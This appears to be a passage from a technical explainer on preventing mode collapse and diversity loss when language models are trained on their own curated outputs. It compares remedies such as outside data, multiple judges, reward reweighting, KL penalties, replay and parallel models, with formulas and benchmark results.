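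Outside data works faster when it makes up a larger share of the training pool. If only 10 of 10,000 samples (0.1%) come from outside, a policy that has already narrowed needs about 700 rounds to close half the gap between its average behavior frequencies and those of the outside source.

The formula leaves out any preference the judge has. The share of outside solutions in the training set also matters when there is one. Suppose tables make up 10% of the outside solutions, and selection multiplies the ratio of tables to equations by 0.8/0.9 each round. If outside solutions are 0.1% of the training set, tables settle at only about 0.09%. If outside solutions are 10%, tables settle at about 5%. A handful of outside samples can therefore offset drift but not a consistent preference.

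Protecting one rare strategy is harder than protecting overall diversity. If a strategy makes up a fraction p of the outside source, the probability that m samples include it is about 1 − e^(−mp), which is only 63% when m = 1/p. A strategy that appears once in 10,000 outside samples therefore needs about 10,000 of them every round for a 63% chance of being included, and even then a single copy can disappear in the next round's sampling.

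Outside data preserves more of a topic's rare items when it is concentrated on that topic. In a simulation with 1,000 items divided into ten topics, Gilestro used the same amount of real data in two ways. Aiming it at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it over all ten preserved 7%.

Trained networks can need more outside data than the formula implies. Gilestro's image autoencoder kept all 30 kinds of digit with about 10% real images, whereas the exact model needed only about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to sharpening. The outside source also has to stay independent of the loop. In another simulation, a lineage whose reference was replaced with its own collapsed output never recovered the lost items.

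### Weaker selection

When a few attempts hold most of the training weight, tempering spreads the weight more evenly. Suppose attempts get weight e^r, rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and n = 1,000. The effective sample size is about 18. Dividing every reward by 2.4 raises it to about 500. Selection then takes 2.4 rounds to change the strategies' ratios as much as one round did before, but drift removes only about 0.5% of diversity over those 2.4 rounds, compared with 5.5% in one round without tempering.

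Tempering requires 2.4 times as many samples, and the strategy with the highest reward still eventually dominates. Giannone and colleagues tested tempering on filters that generate answers, so its benefit in training is a prediction.

Early stopping limits how far selection and amplification can compound. In the 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, stopping after epoch 5 would have avoided about half of the decline in pass@256 with almost no reduction in pass@1.

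### Several judges with different preferences

Repeated curation by one judge leaves only the outputs that this judge scores highest. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that two judges can prevent this. For each selection, the loop uses the first judge with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. With many candidates per selection, the update is:

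new probability = old probability × [q × e^(r₁)/average of e^(r₁) + (1 − q) × e^(r₂)/average of e^(r₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two judges' rewards. Averaging separately for each judge protects rare strategies. If few attempts suit the second judge, the average of e^(r₂) is low, so those attempts get a large boost. If one judge accepts only equations and makes 70% of the selections, while the other accepts only tables, the shares move to 70% equations and 30% tables, even if tables start at 1%. Adding the two rewards would not have this effect, because the sum acts as a single reward and can again leave only one strategy.

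Real judges' preferences overlap more than this. Falahati and colleagues measure the overlap with a leakage factor, κ = e^(−(Δ − 2ε)), where Δ is how much less a judge values the other judge's favorites than its own, and ε is the margin within which an output counts as a favorite. Suppose the first judge makes a fraction q of the selections, and the two judges have leakage factors κ₁ and κ₂. If the share of the first judge's favorites converges, its limit is between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂). With q = 0.5 and both factors at 0.1, the range is 44% to 56%. With both factors at 0.4, it widens to 17% to 83%. If a judge makes only 10% of the selections and its leakage factor is 0.2, the theorem no longer guarantees that its favorites survive.

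The theorem also assumes perfect copying, no sampling error, and some starting probability for both groups of favorites. A third strategy that neither judge rates highly still disappears. The loop must also mix the judges within each round, since one judge scoring a whole round could nearly eliminate the other's favorites. According to its summary, *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* includes tests on image and text generation as well as synthetic examples.

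### Changing the reward to favor rare solutions

Sinha and colleagues cancel the factor p behind policy-gradient amplification by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. In their softmax model, the logits then change at the rate:

rate for outcome i = rᵢ − pᵢ × (sum of all outcomes' rewards)

The rate is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes end up equally common. In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose eight farm attempts include three equation solutions, one supposition and four failures. Dividing a reward of 1 by each strategy's frequency gives 8/3 for each equation solution and 8 for the supposition. After subtracting the group mean of 2, the three equation solutions have a combined advantage of 2 and the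 supposition has an advantage of 6, so the rarer strategy becomes more likely relative to the common one.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark with many valid answers per problem. The trained models recovered this proportion of the valid answers:

| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
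| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 61% |

The method also helped a chemical language model find 7,371 different high-scoring molecules instead of 5,695 under one reward rule. But results varied irregularly with the settings. On causal graphs, with the same lower limit of 0.2 on the estimated frequency, recovery was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64. Dividing by frequency can also magnify a judge's errors, since a wrong answer that the judge accepts once in a group of eight gets the largest reward. The program also has to tell outcomes apart, and if it compares only final answers, it treats all correct farm solutions as the same.

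Lochab and colleagues instead add a uniformity penalty to the objective, in a method called uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO). It gives each correct solution a weight of:

(1 − τ) × its share of correct attempts + τ × an equal share

With τ = 0.5, equation and supposition solutions that occur in a 75:25 ratio would get weights of 62.5:37.5. The more common strategy still has the larger weight, so whether it keeps gaining share depends on the success rate. In an idealized softmax policy, the shares even out only once the success rate exceeds 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, for example, the more common strategy keeps gaining until 80% of attempts are correct. Inverse probability scaling evens out the shares of equally rewarded strategies at any success rate.

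Lochab and colleagues trained three models on math problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The variety of equations in correct solutions rose from 0.182 to 0.215, and training took about as long as with GRPO. However, UCPO estimates shares from the probability of each response's full text, so an unusual phrasing of a common method can get as much extra weight as a new method. An entropy-based bonus also did almost as well on the larger DeepSeek model, with a pass@64 of 83.1%.

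GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, change the target distribution. They raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until the target makes them as likely as its favorite good answer. For two equally rewarded answers, their formula for the target implies a bonus of:

β × ln(reference probability of the common answer / reference probability of the rare answer)

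If the reference model gives two correct answers in a 97:3 ratio and β = 0.1, the rare answer needs a bonus of about 0.35. With β = 0.001, the bonus is only 0.0035, which might be too small to have much effect before amplification favors the common answer. GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models on tasks with and without automatic checks and in a chemical model.

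### Penalizing abandoned strategies

The usual KL penalty does little to stop a policy from abandoning a strategy completely. This penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own outputs, so an abandoned strategy stops contributing to it. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs and keeps growing as the policy makes one of them less likely. Suppose the reference model splits its answers 90:10 between two strategies:

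| Policy's share for the rarer strategy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.11 | 1.06 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, put forward KL into practice by sampling solutions from the initial model before training. They set aside the problems that it solved at least six times out of eight, and had the model rehearse its stored solutions to them. On the remaining problems, they ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on a set called Bird, then also tested it on Spider, which covers other databases, and on six math benchmarks:

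| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, pass@k average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward KL had no advantage over reverse KL in pass@16 on the training task, but it prevented much of the forgetting on other tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the type of divergence, because the forward-KL method also divided the problems into two sets.

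Too much rehearsal lowers single-answer accuracy. In a variant of the method that uses a related divergence, rehearsing solutions to every problem raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the initial model's score, but lowered single-answer accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

The gains were weaker when Li, Galhotra and Cardie separately tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It preserved slightly more variety in equations than GRPO, but its average pass@8 was slightly lower for the smaller model and two points lower for the larger one. *SAGE* (2026) also warns that weakening or replacing the usual KL penalty often makes training unstable, which can lead to reward hacking or lower pass@1.

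When two answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a forward KL penalty keeps the reference model's ratio between them rather than making them equally common. The penalty therefore protects a strategy that the reference model used 10% of the time much better than one it used 0.01% of the time.

### Replaying solutions the model has already found

Replay keeps a strategy in the training data even after the policy stops producing it. In a method called Re:Max, d'Aliberti and colleagues keep a separate store for each training problem. The first time a correct strategy appears, they save that solution, and later appearances change nothing. Training then adds a loss:

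replay loss = −average over stored solutions of (log-probability of the solution / its length)

Each strategy has one stored solution, so the model trains as much on a strategy it found once as on one it found a thousand times. This technique samples no extra attempts, but each visit to a problem adds an update on up to 16 stored solutions.

Compared with Dr.GRPO, Re:Max raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's pass@8 on ModeBench by 90% and gave it 1.9 times as many effective strategies. A control experiment that replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model found them produced about the same average accuracy as Re:Max but less diversity. The accuracy gain therefore seems to come from replaying past successes, while weighting them equally accounts for part of the diversity gain.

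d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested whether the extra strategies were useful. They took eight answers to a problem, removed an option such as an ingredient or a color, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left. This supports the robustness argument more directly than the math benchmarks do, though only for tasks in which a change disables specific answers.

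Re:Max can preserve only what the model finds during training. On the Python and PantryPlan tasks, where the initial model's outputs were already varied, a KL penalty preserved more diversity than replay did. Li, Galhotra and Cardie address this limitation by storing solutions from the initial model. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 7,500 math problems and kept up to three correct solutions per problem, choosing ones whose embeddings were far apart.

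Their adaptive replay practices a stored solution only if training has made it less likely. Let b be the average drop in the log-probability of its tokens since the start of training. The solution's weight is:

weight = max(1 − e^(−b), 0)

A solution whose tokens have become half as likely on average (b = ln 2) gets a weight of 0.5, and one that has become more likely gets a weight of 0. A similar rule concentrates the update on the tokens that lost the most probability.

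With Qwen2.5-1.5B, adaptive replay raised average pass@1 from GRPO's 37.9% to 41.2%, and pass@8 from 60.2% to 61.1%. It also prevented about 40% of the drop in equation variety that GRPO caused. Only 0% to 4% of the initial model's correct solutions became at least ten times less likely, even on problems outside the training set. Constantly replaying every stored solution preserved about as much variety but left pass@1 at 37.6%, so replaying selectively mainly protected the model's ability to improve.

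### Rewarding novelty without an answer key

When training treats the majority answer as correct, it can make a wrong consensus harder to overturn. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, counter this with EVOL-RL, which also rewards unusual reasoning. Answers that match the majority score between 0.5 and 1, and other valid answers score between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, an answer scores higher the less its reasoning resembles that of the others. A minority answer with unusual reasoning therefore loses less probability than one with typical reasoning, but it never scores above a majority answer.

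Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the AIME 2024 problems without showing it the answers, then tested it on the 2025 problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote alone | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Most of the improvement over plain majority voting came from the method's other parts, an entropy bonus and looser clipping of probability increases. The novelty reward added 4.6 percentage points to pass@16. It relies on embeddings, so it can also reward a new phrasing of an old approach.

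### Training several models in parallel

When one model loses a strategy, others trained alongside it can preserve it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* divided a fixed training set among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. After each round, it pooled their output, shuffled it and divided it again. A single model performed best over the first two or three rounds, but four models had the best average over ten rounds. Sixteen models started worse, because each saw only a sixteenth of the data, but they improved over time.

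Drift doesn't explain this benefit, since the pooled sample was the same size however many models wrote it. Hodel and West, who ran the study, suggest that dissimilar models can correct each other's errors. Their experiment had no judge, used models of at most 355 million parameters, and measured perplexity, so it doesn't show whether separate models would preserve more strategies in a self-training loop.

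Gilestro gives a formula for how often at least one of N models still has a given item:

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

Here q is each model's probability of having the item, and ρ is the correlation between models. With four models and q = 0.3, the result is 76% if the models are independent but 53% if ρ = 0.5. Gilestro also finds that training a new model on the average of the others' outputs cancels the benefit of having several models. If only one of four models uses a strategy, averaging cuts the strategy's share to a quarter of what it was in that model, so a rare strategy is again easy to lose.

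### What each remedy can bring back

Reweighting methods act only on attempts in the current batch, and replay acts only on solutions that someone has stored. Outside data is the only remedy here that can supply a strategy no model in the loop has produced:

| Remedy | Can it bring back a strategy missing from current attempts? | Main training tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | Yes, if the data contains it | Small networks |
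| Several judges | No | Synthetic examples, images and text |
| Inverse probability scaling | No | Problems with many valid answers, molecules |
| UCPO | No | Math, up to 7 billion parameters |
| Reward adjustment by GX-Chen and colleagues | No | Language tasks with and without automatic checks, molecules |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | Yes, if the initial model's stored solutions include it | Math and database queries, up to 32 billion parameters |
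| Re:Max | Yes, if training found it earlier | ModeBench, up to 3 billion parameters |
| Adaptive replay | Yes, if the initial model's stored solutions include it | Math, up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| EVOL-RL | No | Math and science questions, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Parallel models | Yes, if another model still uses it | General text, up to 355 million parameters |

Most of these tests used small models and tasks whose answers a program can check. There is some evidence for the reward adjustment and for using several judges from tasks without such a check. On those tasks, replay with one example per strategy also requires deciding which solutions count as different.

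A developer could combine outside data with replay by adding one human-written table solution to the store and replaying it every round, instead of collecting enough outside data each round to include one by chance. But Li, Galhotra and Cardie found that their 0.5-billion-parameter model assigned lower probability to expert solutions than to its own, and they argue that such unfamiliar text can be a weaker training signal. A model might therefore learn the wording of that single example without learning to use tables on other problems.
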